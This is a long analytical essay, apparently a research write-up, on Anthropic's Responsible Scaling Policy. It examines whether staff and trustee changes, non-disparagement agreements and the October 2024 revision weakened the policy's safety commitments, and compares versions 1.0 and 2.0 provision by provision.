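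None of this shows that Karnofsky's arguments are wrong. Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics, says Karnofsky has been clear and consistent about the RSP for years. But people with a large stake in a conclusion can come to believe it sincerely, so Karnofsky's sincerity is weak evidence about why the company acted. The dates of the revisions are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's account of their own motives.

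### What each explanation predicts about timing

If the RSP was a first draft that needed correcting, Anthropic would try a rule, find a fault it could describe and fix it, whether or not the rule was about to become burdensome. Some fixes should make the policy stricter, since a first draft is unlikely to err only by being too strict. If Anthropic instead relaxes rules when they become burdensome, it should loosen them just before they would delay a model.

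| Explanation | When a provision loosens | What happens to other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a first draft | After the company has tried the rule and found a fault | Some tighten, including costly ones |
| Relaxing costly rules | Shortly before the requirement would delay training or release | Those that tighten are mostly cheap or concern the distant future |
| Departures | During or soon after the exit of someone who defended it | Those whose defenders stayed change less |

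The first two predictions overlap, because a company often learns that a requirement is too demanding by trying to meet it. The February 2026 revision fits both. Anthropic had more than two years of experience with the policy by then, and says it chose to restructure the RSP "before we reach these higher levels". A critic would say that a company would want to escape the requirements for those levels just before they applied.

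Karnofsky did not want to wait because he thought the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. He also feared that other developers would learn from a last-minute change to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, preferred an early announcement to a change on the day the rule applied.

If a fault was obvious from the start, experience cannot explain its correction. Karnofsky admits that in 2023 he already thought it would be unachievable to protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He says he learned later that people would treat the rules as hard commitments, and that this would distort the company's priorities and risk assessments. For the security requirement, then, experience explains why he came to see an impossible goal as harmful, but not how the goal got into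 the policy.

Anthropic's handling of the ASL-3 safeguards is evidence against the critics' view that it drops every rule once it becomes a burden. The company activated the safeguards as a precaution, without proof that its model needed them, and accepted the engineering work and customer complaints that followed. Version 3.0 kept them in place.

The critics could make a narrower claim, that Anthropic pays for safeguards it can afford and rewrites the rules that would make it stop. Mowshowitz lists among the RSP's failures that some requirements changed "when inconvenient". Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which is the timing the critics' explanation predicts.

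## Was Anthropic's safety leadership stable from 2023 to 2025?

Through the end of 2025 Anthropic kept the executives who wrote the RSP and those who could propose changes to it. It lost one prominent alignment researcher, John Schulman, who left about eight weeks before version 2.1 took effect. Turnover was higher among the outsiders who oversaw the company. Two of the LTBT's five original trustees and a director who specialised in AI governance left before the first revision.

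### The people who wrote the first version

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the chief executive said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months. He wrote several drafts from scratch and proposed the system of AI Safety Levels. An unnamed co-founder spent half their time on the policy over the same period.

All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic at the end of 2025: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. *Jared Kaplan*, a NeuronFeed profile page, lists all of them except Clark in their posts in 2026, and Clark also remained. Departures at the top of the company therefore did not weaken the policy by removing everyone who remembered why its rules exist.

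### The handover from McCandlish to Kaplan

Version 1.0 did not name the RSO, but Amodei told the summit on 1 November 2023 that an officer was already in place. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 15 October, named Kaplan, the chief science officer, as the new RSO. He succeeded McCandlish, the chief technology officer, who had held the role "over the last year" and overseen the policy's initial implementation.

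McCandlish had also spoken for the policy at its launch, in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*. He was probably the first RSO and probably took the post in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not give a start date.

Anthropic did not say outright why the post changed hands either, only that McCandlish would keep focusing on his duties as chief technology officer and that the company was expanding its work on the RSP. Five months earlier, its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described the work as complex enough to need "a high level of central coordination" and said the company was building a team to provide it. Most likely, the job had become too large for McCandlish to do while also serving as chief technology officer.

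On the day of the handover, Anthropic also disclosed the results of its first compliance review, which found some lapses during McCandlish's year, such as a set of tests finished three days late. The lapses may have contributed to the handover, but they were small, and Anthropic did not connect them to it. McCandlish kept his executive post, and there is no public sign that he opposed the new version of the policy.

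McCandlish was still at Anthropic a year later. When Rahul Patil became chief technology officer in October 2025, Anthropic announced that McCandlish was taking the new role of chief architect and would continue to lead pretraining, the main stage of model training.

Version 2.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment, so the company must have prepared it while McCandlish was RSO. This limits how much the handover can explain. Kaplan held the post for both 2025 revisions.

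Stable leadership can leave dissenters with few people to appeal to, and the handover concentrated responsibility for safety in one person. Kaplan was already Leike's manager, according to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*, and Kaplan later managed Karnofsky too. As RSO, he also received employees' anonymous reports that the company was breaking the policy. Staff who did not trust the RSO could go to the board instead, but in mid-2024 the director who handled such reports was Daniela Amodei, another co-founder.

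### The Head of Responsible Scaling

When Anthropic announced the handover, it advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to lead the team that tests models' abilities, plans safeguards and drafts the policy. The person would make key recommendations to the company's leaders. The salary was $345,000 to $475,000. A jobs site removed its copy of the advertisement, *Head of Responsible Scaling*, on 5 November 2024, three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic may have filled the job, changed its plans or let the listing lapse.

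Karnofsky, who joined in January 2025 to work on the RSP, seems to have taken on part of the advertised job without the title. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the company gave his title only as "member of technical staff". The Berkman Klein Center's affiliate profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, uses the same title and says he focuses on the policy's design.

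A year later, Anthropic advertised for a programme manager to join its RSP team, whose tasks included proposing revisions. The advertisement, *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not mention a head of the team. Anthropic may never have filled the post as advertised, though it could have done so without announcing it.

### The arrivals from OpenAI

Leike announced his move on 28 May 2024, as PYMNTS reported in *Former OpenAI Safety Head Jan Leike Joins Anthropic*, less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. He wrote that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission", in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). His team would work on three problems:

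- scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check
- weak-to-strong generalisation, which asks whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave well
- automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to do some of the safety research themselves

Data Phoenix reported that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would work under him and that he was also recruiting.

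Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced on 5 August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Durk Kingma, another OpenAI co-founder, followed on 1 October, but he had left OpenAI in 2018 and had worked at Google since then. He was known for fundamental work on machine learning rather than for safety, so his arrival is weak evidence about whether safety researchers were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic.

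All three had announced their moves before version 2.0 took effect. In the five months before that first revision, Anthropic had gained well-known safety researchers and had not publicly lost any.

None of the three is documented as having helped draft the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the teams that contributed to the RSP and said a dedicated RSP team handled policy drafting. The Alignment Science team developed safety measures for ASL-3 and above, tested models for misalignment-related abilities, and ran an internal group that looked for weaknesses in the company's own assessments. Leike's research was closest to this work. He and his colleagues may well have influenced what the policy required, but their announced jobs gave them no formal say in it.

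Karnofsky is the only prominent recruit of the period with a documented role in designing the policy. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, but he came to Anthropic from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he had written about similar voluntary commitments.

Anthropic's founders had made the same move as the newcomers. Mathews and Goldman note that the Amodeis and other early employees left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. People with that history would probably notice if Anthropic started doing the same.

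### Schulman's departure

News organisations reported on 6 February 2025 that Schulman had left Anthropic, six months after he announced his move to the company. He soon confirmed it, saying he had enjoyed working with his colleagues but had found another opportunity extremely compelling. He became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

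Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March, 53 days after those reports, and version 2.2 on 14 May. This order fits the explanation that departures drove the revisions, and Schulman probably left while Anthropic was drafting version 2.1 or shortly before. It is less clear that he counts as a senior safety leader, since Anthropic never announced him as the head of a safety team. Counting him as one is the assumption most favorable to the explanation.

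Even so, his departure could explain the policy change only if he had also defended a provision that Anthropic then loosened. He never publicly said that he had, and he gave no sign of leaving over the policy. He had been at the company for only half a year, so he was also unlikely to be the only person who understood some part of the policy.

Karnofsky's arrival may explain the later rewrite at least as well as Schulman's exit does, because Karnofsky began pushing for it the month after he joined. A count of departures would miss the influence of new arrivals with different ideas about the policy.

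Jason Clinton had been chief information security officer since 2023 and was still giving interviews in that role in April 2025, a few weeks before version 2.2 took effect. His tenure is also relevant because version 2.2 changed a security standard, and because under version 1.0 the security chief was among those who would decide whether to delete a dangerous model's weights.

No other comparable exit from Anthropic's safety leadership before 2026 is on the public record. Less prominent researchers could have left without anyone outside the company noticing.

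### Trustees and directors

The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists the five original trustees. Anthropic's board chose them after a year-long search. They served one-year terms, and the trust was to elect future trustees.

| Original trustee | Position in 2023 | Left the trust before version 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation | Yes, December 2023 |
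| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Yes, April 2024 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity | No |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | No |

Matheny stepped down to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither resigned in protest, but they were the two trustees who knew most about AI and security. The trust added no new members until June 2025, when it appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust, which the board had to consult, had three members during all three revisions between 2023 and 2025.

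Christiano's departure best fits the theory that safety staff departures explain the revisions. He had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies before Anthropic adopted one, so he was unusually well placed to notice if a revision gave up an important commitment. He left six months before the first revision.

However, he was not part of the company's safety leadership, and when he left, the board lost only an expert opinion that it was free to ignore.

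The board also changed in May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left his seat, and the trust appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Directors vote on revisions, so Muehlhauser gave up a formal power that Leike and Schulman never had at Anthropic. How he would have voted on version 2.0 is not public, and one vote would probably not have decided the outcome.

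### What the retention figures measure

The usual evidence that few people leave Anthropic comes from a May report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals. The report put Anthropic's retention at 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

News reports described the measure differently. Fortune (2025) wrote that it covered employees hired over the previous two years. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) gives a more workable definition, the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that Anthropic had hired these people between 2021 and early 2023.

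On that definition, everyone in the sample joined Anthropic before the RSP existed, and for the earliest recruits the two years were over by the time the company published it. Schulman arrived too late to be included. Leike's departure from OpenAI was the best-known safety resignation of 2024, but he would count as retained by OpenAI because he had joined in 2021. The measure is therefore of little use for judging whether safety leaders stay.

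The figures also cover staff in general, so the departure rate could still be high among a small group of safety researchers. An 80% retention rate means that one recruit in five left within two years. Anthropic's rate is substantially higher than OpenAI's but only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's, a gap that would amount to three people among 150 recruits.

SignalFire also found that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that nearly 11 came from DeepMind for each one who left to go there. Its researchers thought this was partly to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff for rivals to recruit. The ratios show where engineers wanted to work, but not how many left Anthropic overall or why.

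In August 2025 SignalFire published a second report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, which covered engineers and named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retention. Anthropic stood out instead for hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI and 1.17 at Google, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

That ratio depends heavily on growth. If two companies each have 1,000 engineers, one that hires 536 and loses 200 has the same ratio as one that hires 134 and loses 50, although it loses four times as many people. Semafor cautioned in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because both companies were still so small and young.

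DeepMind's position may have worsened since then. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 that share was only 18.6%, according to data from the research firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). These figures cover only hiring, so they don't show whether DeepMind is keeping its existing staff.

The retention data suggest only that Anthropic kept its early recruits better than OpenAI did and about as well as DeepMind did. The evidence that its safety leaders stayed comes from the records of named individuals.

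### Whether silence meant agreement

Few departures and little public complaint might mean that staff accepted the changes to the policy, or that those who objected could not say so. In mid-2024, weeks after the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, Habryka alleged that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, which barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to.

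Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he received a cash payment as part of the agreement and had no equity at stake. The agreement barred each side from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and a separate clause kept its "terms and existence" confidential. He could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British employment law, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him.

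McCandlish, then the RSO, replied for the company that it had never tied such agreements to vested equity, the shares employees have already earned. This was an important difference from OpenAI. But Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said it had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

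He added that former staff could disclose that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about disclosure. Calling them unclear was too generous to the company in at least one case, since Nanda's agreement was explicit.

The number of people who signed is not known. Companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, and another employee who left in 2023 said he had not received one. Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses when he asked. Version 2.0 then added the change to the RSP, requiring any non-disparagement clause to allow people to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

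The silence of former employees before the summer of 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what they thought. All three revisions came later, after Anthropic had publicly said it would not enforce such terms against people who raised safety concerns. People who left over version 2.0, 2.1 or 2.2 could have said so with much less legal risk, although some may not have trusted the promise or may have wanted to stay on good terms with former colleagues.

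Nanda had few complaints once he was free to speak. He was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to push the frontier of AI abilities, and he wanted it to explain what he called a "clear shift in policies since Claude 1.0". But he is only one person, and he had left more than a year before the RSP took effect.

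Current employees have other reasons to keep quiet. A commenter replying to Nanda worried that technical researchers would be disappointed by Anthropic's policy work but defer to the company's leaders because policy was complicated. The commenter thought this deference weakened what had once seemed a safeguard against misconduct by Anthropic, the threat that safety researchers would quit or speak out. The comment was about lobbying and regulation, but staff could also defer to leaders on a long technical document that most of them had no part in writing.

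Money may also have kept employees at Anthropic. A funding round in early 2025 valued the company at $60 billion, and OODA Loop put its value at $170 billion later that year. Employees with shares had a strong incentive to stay, whatever they thought of the latest policy revision.

Some disagreement may have stayed inside the company. Anthropic sent all employees quarterly updates on its progress towards future safeguards and said their suggestions for improving the policy had been "immensely helpful". If staff objected to a revision and were overruled, outsiders would probably not have heard about it.

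### Arrivals, handovers and exits

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 (probably) | McCandlish becomes the first RSO | Appointment |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the LTBT | Trustee change |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves the LTBT | Trustee change |
| 28 May 2024 | Leike announces that he has joined from OpenAI | Arrival |
| May 2024 | Muehlhauser leaves the board and Kreps joins it | Director change |
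| 5 August 2024 | Schulman announces his move from OpenAI | Arrival |
| 1 October 2024 | Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder, announces that he is joining | Arrival |
| 15 October 2024 | Kaplan succeeds McCandlish as RSO | Handover |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 takes effect | Revision |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins to work on the RSP | Arrival |
| Early February 2025 | Schulman leaves | Exit |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 takes effect | Revision |
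| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect | Revision |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins the LTBT | Trustee change |
| October 2025 | Patil succeeds McCandlish as chief technology officer, and McCandlish becomes chief architect | Handover |

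## Did the October 2024 revision weaken the policy?

Version 2.0 loosened more of the RSP's rules than it tightened, before any senior safety leader had left Anthropic. It gave the company more freedom to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards and what those safeguards had to include. But it also added reports and reviews that made those decisions easier for others to check.

Anthropic presented the update as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept its core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The update did keep the wording of that commitment, but it changed the rules that put it into practice.

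### The two versions compared

Version 2.0 reorganised the policy around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. "ASL" now referred only to the safeguards, no longer to the models. The table compares the text of Versions 1.0 and 2.0.

| Provision | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous abilities | Passing half of a set of 2–8 hour tasks triggers ASL-3 | Similar abilities trigger more testing and preparation | Weaker |
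| Cyberattack abilities | Trigger ASL-3 if they substantially raise the risk of catastrophe | Anthropic studies them, with no set safeguards | Weaker |
| AI research abilities | A guess about ASL-4 | A defined threshold requiring at least ASL-3 security | Stronger |
| How Anthropic judges a model | Warning tests trigger a response | Staff must make a case that the model is below the thresholds | Unclear |
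| Longest gap between tests | Three months | Six months | Weaker |
| Safety buffer | 6x effective compute | Informal forecasts | Weaker |
| Effort spent drawing out abilities | Counts anything achievable for under 1% of training cost | Matches what realistic attackers could do | Unclear |
| ASL-2 security | Includes monitoring for distillation and other scaled attacks | Drops this | Weaker |
| ASL-3 security | Theft must be expensive even for states | Excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Weaker |
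| ASL-3 deployment | Sets some fixed minimums, such as keeping logs for 30 days | Sets general goals | Weaker |
| Defining ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model | Before deploying one, with conflicting wording on training | Unclear |
| Model with inadequate safeguards | Stop adding customers, or lock down the weights | Use interim measures, then withdraw the model or delete the weights if those fail | Unclear |
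| Money for a pause | Manage finances so that a pause is possible | Drops this | Weaker |
| Escape clause | Extreme emergencies | Competitors without equivalent safeguards | Weaker |
| Implementation reports | Quarterly, to the board and the LTBT | Regular updates to the board on noncompliance | Weaker |
| Evidence and review | Test results go to the board and the LTBT | Adds formal reports, internal critique, outside input and compliance reviews | Stronger |
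| RSO's duties | Carrying out the policy and reporting on it | Adds duties such as reviewing contracts and securing resources | Stronger |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | A reporting policy by the time Anthropic reaches ASL-3 | Immediate protection from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement terms | Stronger |

Ten of the 18 changes weaken the policy, four strengthen it, and four have an unclear effect. Dividing the text differently would give different totals, and the changes vary widely in importance. For example, a longer gap between tests matters less than a wider escape clause.

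### Which abilities trigger safeguards

Under version 1.0, a model that could complete half of the sample autonomy tasks needed the full set of ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this level of ability into a "checkpoint". When a model reached it, Anthropic would test for more serious abilities, publish an update on its security and work out the safeguards for the next threshold in more detail. Anthropic would only "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

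Anthropic said it chose the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed these abilities did not call for ASL-3. Critics complained that it had not said why it changed its mind about something as worrying as early signs of self-replication.

The new threshold for AI research is much higher. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying estimates of the gains from more computing power (4.2x), more efficient algorithms (2.8x) and improvements made after training (3x). A dramatic acceleration would mean two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

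A model past this threshold needs at least ASL-3 security. Any model that capable would very probably have triggered ASL-3 under the old autonomy test, and version 1.0 would have required the deployment safeguards too. The revision is an improvement because Anthropic expected to also require protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own, whereas version 1.0 had offered only guesses about such a model. But Anthropic put off specifying these requirements until a model reached the checkpoint.

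Version 2.0's weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Version 1.0 had covered any substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe. One critic saw little difference, except that the new wording might not cover help given to moderately sophisticated groups.

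The difference is clearer for cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covered them in its general misuse test and also required experts to probe an ASL-3 model for cybersecurity risks before release. Version 2.0 moved them to a list of abilities that "may require stronger safeguards" and allowed Anthropic to test for them after deployment. The changelog does not list this change.

### Who decides

The most disputed change concerns how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 1.0, if a model passed a warning test, the company had to respond. Version 2.0 instead requires staff to argue that the model is far enough below every threshold. They must:

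- identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm
- run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain the results
- show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot draw those skills out
- forecast how the results might change before the next round of tests

Staff make the case in a Capability Report that a model has not crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If Anthropic can't make the case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

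Critics objected that this replaced a measurable trigger with the private judgement of two executives, one of whom runs a company that earns money by releasing models. They had expected the RSP to become more specific as Anthropic learned more, but it had become vaguer. One critic, who had never thought version 1.0 constrained Anthropic much, still called the old trigger more objective.

The old rules were less firm than this suggests. Version 1.0 called its five autonomy tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change. It also allowed Anthropic to decide that a test it had triggered was too cautious and write another. A defender of version 2.0 added that the chief executive cannot clear a model alone, because staff must first produce a report arguing that the model is below the thresholds. In practice, he can only approve or reject that report.

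That is a real limit, but the staff who write the report work for the people who approve it. Under version 1.0, the board provided an outside check because it had to approve any new test as a change to the policy. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Under version 2.0, the board and the LTBT receive the report and the decision before Anthropic deploys the model, but neither has to agree.

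In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that specifying worrying test results in advance helped it resist "production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", although the resulting thresholds could be crude. In the October revision, it gave up that protection to avoid crude thresholds.

On the other hand, the new rule puts the burden of proof on the company. Version 1.0 let Anthropic carry on unless a test showed danger, but under version 2.0 uncertainty alone can require ASL-3. Such uncertainty led Anthropic to activate the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The revision made the trigger less objective but easier to set off, and whether it weakened the policy overall depends on how honestly the company judges its own case.

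### How often and how thoroughly to test

Both versions require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Version 2.0 doubled the time limit between assessments from three months to six and let the RSO order one at any time. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is plausible, since Anthropic had reported in May that trials with human subjects and realistic computer environments took a lot of time and engineering work. But the longer interval still allows the company to wait longer before checking what better tools and fine-tuning have added to a model.

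The 6x buffer was meant to give early warning. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at effective compute D, and a model has reached half of D without staff realising how close it is. Under version 2.0, the next assessment triggered by compute could come at 2D, well past the danger point. A correctly designed test would have triggered at D/6 under version 1.0. Version 2.0 relies on staff to forecast the danger, and lets the RSO order an assessment after a smaller increase than 4x if a model is only just below a threshold.

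Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature for anyone to say confidently how large a buffer should be. That is a good reason to doubt that six was the right number, but a weaker reason to have no minimum, because a company that can't predict when an ability will appear would normally want a bigger buffer.

The effect of replacing the rule about 1% of training cost is harder to judge. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the rule covered abilities that up to $500,000 of further work could bring out. For a $1 billion model, the figure would be $10 million, more than most criminal groups could spend. Version 2.0 uses a standard based on what a realistic attacker could achieve, which could be stricter for a cheap model and looser for an expensive one. It also requires at least basic fine-tuning, including training the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less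 often.

### Weaker and vaguer safeguards

One of the weakened provisions applied to models Anthropic was already selling, all of which were under ASL-2. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to monitoring for large-scale attempts to extract a model's details through its answers, such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic removed the commitment because ASL-2 models did not yet have dangerous abilities for an attacker to copy. That reason fits the RSP's focus on catastrophe, but the company still dropped something it had promised to do.

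For ASL-3, Anthropic replaced lists of specific measures with goals. Its security now had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. State programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, whereas version 1.0 had said that even states should not be able to steal the weights without significant expense. This may have made little practical difference, since security that stops organised criminals would also raise a state's costs. The new version added an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or related tasks. Anthropic said the figure was already about 8% in May.

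The revision removed several details from the deployment rules. Under Version 1.0, Anthropic had to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and world-class experts were expected to spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get past the safeguards. Version 2.0 calls for "any necessary retention of logs" and doesn't specify how long expert testing should last.

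The revision also changed what the experts have to show. They must now show that attackers are highly unlikely to *consistently* get information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". That wording does not exclude competitors' models. Version 1.0 had ruled out comparisons with other companies' models to prevent a race to the bottom, and version 2.0 uses the online resources of 2023 as the baseline for its weapons threshold. Anthropic may have meant the same baseline here, but it did not say so.

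If a model needs safeguards that are not ready, version 2.0 allows temporary measures that give "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Where several measures are safe enough, Anthropic will choose the one that affects customers least. If none is adequate, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights, which is firmer than the old promise to consider deletion. But version 2.0 sets no deadline for replacing the temporary measures, and it no longer requires Anthropic to stop taking on new customers for the model in the meantime.

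Two other changes affect the pause. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, whereas version 2.0 requires an assessment against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying one. One passage in version 2.0 also makes further training depend on that assessment, but a footnote treats ASL-3 security alone as sufficient to continue. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would tell "internal stakeholders" that pauses were possible and rehearse them, but the policy omits the earlier promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause.

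### The escape clause

Version 1.0 allowed substantial loosening only in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

In version 2.0, the clause applies if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

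The 2024 revision no longer requires the other developer to be malicious or catastrophe to be imminent. An ordinary competitor with a dangerous model and poor security could be enough. Anthropic also changed its justification. In 2023 it imagined needing powerful AI to help stop an attacker, but in 2024 it reasoned that its own model would add little to an existing danger. That reasoning is close to the comparison with competitors that version 1.0 had ruled out.

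The revision also replaced Anthropic's duties to consult government authorities and, where possible, make its case publicly. Anthropic instead promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Executives would still need the board's approval to relax the safeguards, and the board would have to consult the LTBT first, because the clause appears in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. In the clause, Anthropic states in advance a reason it might ask for that approval.

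GovAI describes the clause as "broadened in the second version" and concludes that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always carried such a warning, which fits the October 2024 text but not the emergency clause before it. Anthropic errs in the opposite direction in version 3.4, where it writes that its previous policy committed it to reducing risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That description overlooks the footnote.

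The changelog in version 2.0 does not mention two changes that made a pause less likely, one to the old clause and one to the promise about finances. Both rules had been among the "procedural commitments". The changelog does mention changes to that group, but its examples are all additions, such as new duties for the RSO and outside expert input. Anthropic said it was describing only the most notable changes.

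### What became stricter

The new reports are the main improvement. Besides the Capability Report, Anthropic must write a Safeguards Report explaining why its protections meet the required standard. It must also reapprove ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic publishes summaries of both reports when it deploys a model. Employees can read internal summaries, and a smaller group sees nearly complete versions to look for technical problems.

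Anthropic also promised to seek comments from internal teams and outside experts on its assessments. For most decisions, the comments are meant to improve future methods and may arrive after the chief executive and RSO have decided. For "high-stakes issues", the chief executive and RSO will "likely" ask for comments before deciding. The company would notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. About once a year, it would also commission a third party to check whether it had followed the RSP's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

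These additions give outsiders and employees more to criticise, but almost none lets anyone other than the decision-makers stop a release. In May, Anthropic had suggested that it could go further by pairing general security goals with detailed lists of controls, a review by disinterested experts and board approval. In October, it gave the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who only have to tell the board.

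The Responsible Scaling Officer's wider role also has a drawback, because it gave the officer more discretion while the revision dropped the requirement to send the Long-Term Benefit Trust a quarterly report on implementation.

### The rules Anthropic had missed

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, all of which it said posed minimal risk. In three cases, the same conduct would not have broken the new policy.

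| Shortfall | Change in version 2.0 | Would the same conduct comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | Six-month interval | Yes |
| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | No preset tasks | Yes |
| Some tests left out basic ways of getting better answers | Tests must match what realistic attackers could do | Probably not |
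| Tests in one area were not designed to give a 6x buffer | No fixed buffer | Yes |

The exception involved two simple techniques: asking a model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. Any competent attacker would use both, so testing without them would probably still fall short. Anthropic said it had started to track such gaps systematically, which is a good response to breaking a sensible rule.

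Three days is a trivial delay, and Anthropic says its teams used the time to improve the tests. The delay alone would have justified only a short grace period, so the case for doubling the interval rests on the claim that the schedule had been producing rushed work. The buffer is more troubling because Anthropic had relied on rough predictions in place of the margin it promised. It then removed the requirement, even though it admitted that precise predictions might become necessary as models improved.

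After the RSP's first year, Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. It deserves credit for disclosing failures that outsiders could hardly have found. But when a company can rewrite the rules it breaks, a good compliance record under the new version is weak evidence that it has become more careful.

### Whether experience explains the changes

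The testing changes fit Anthropic's account that it was correcting a first draft. Teams had run the tests for a year and found specific problems with them. Some of the fixes made the RSP stricter. Anthropic had also explained much of its thinking in May, writing that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last where research questions remained open.

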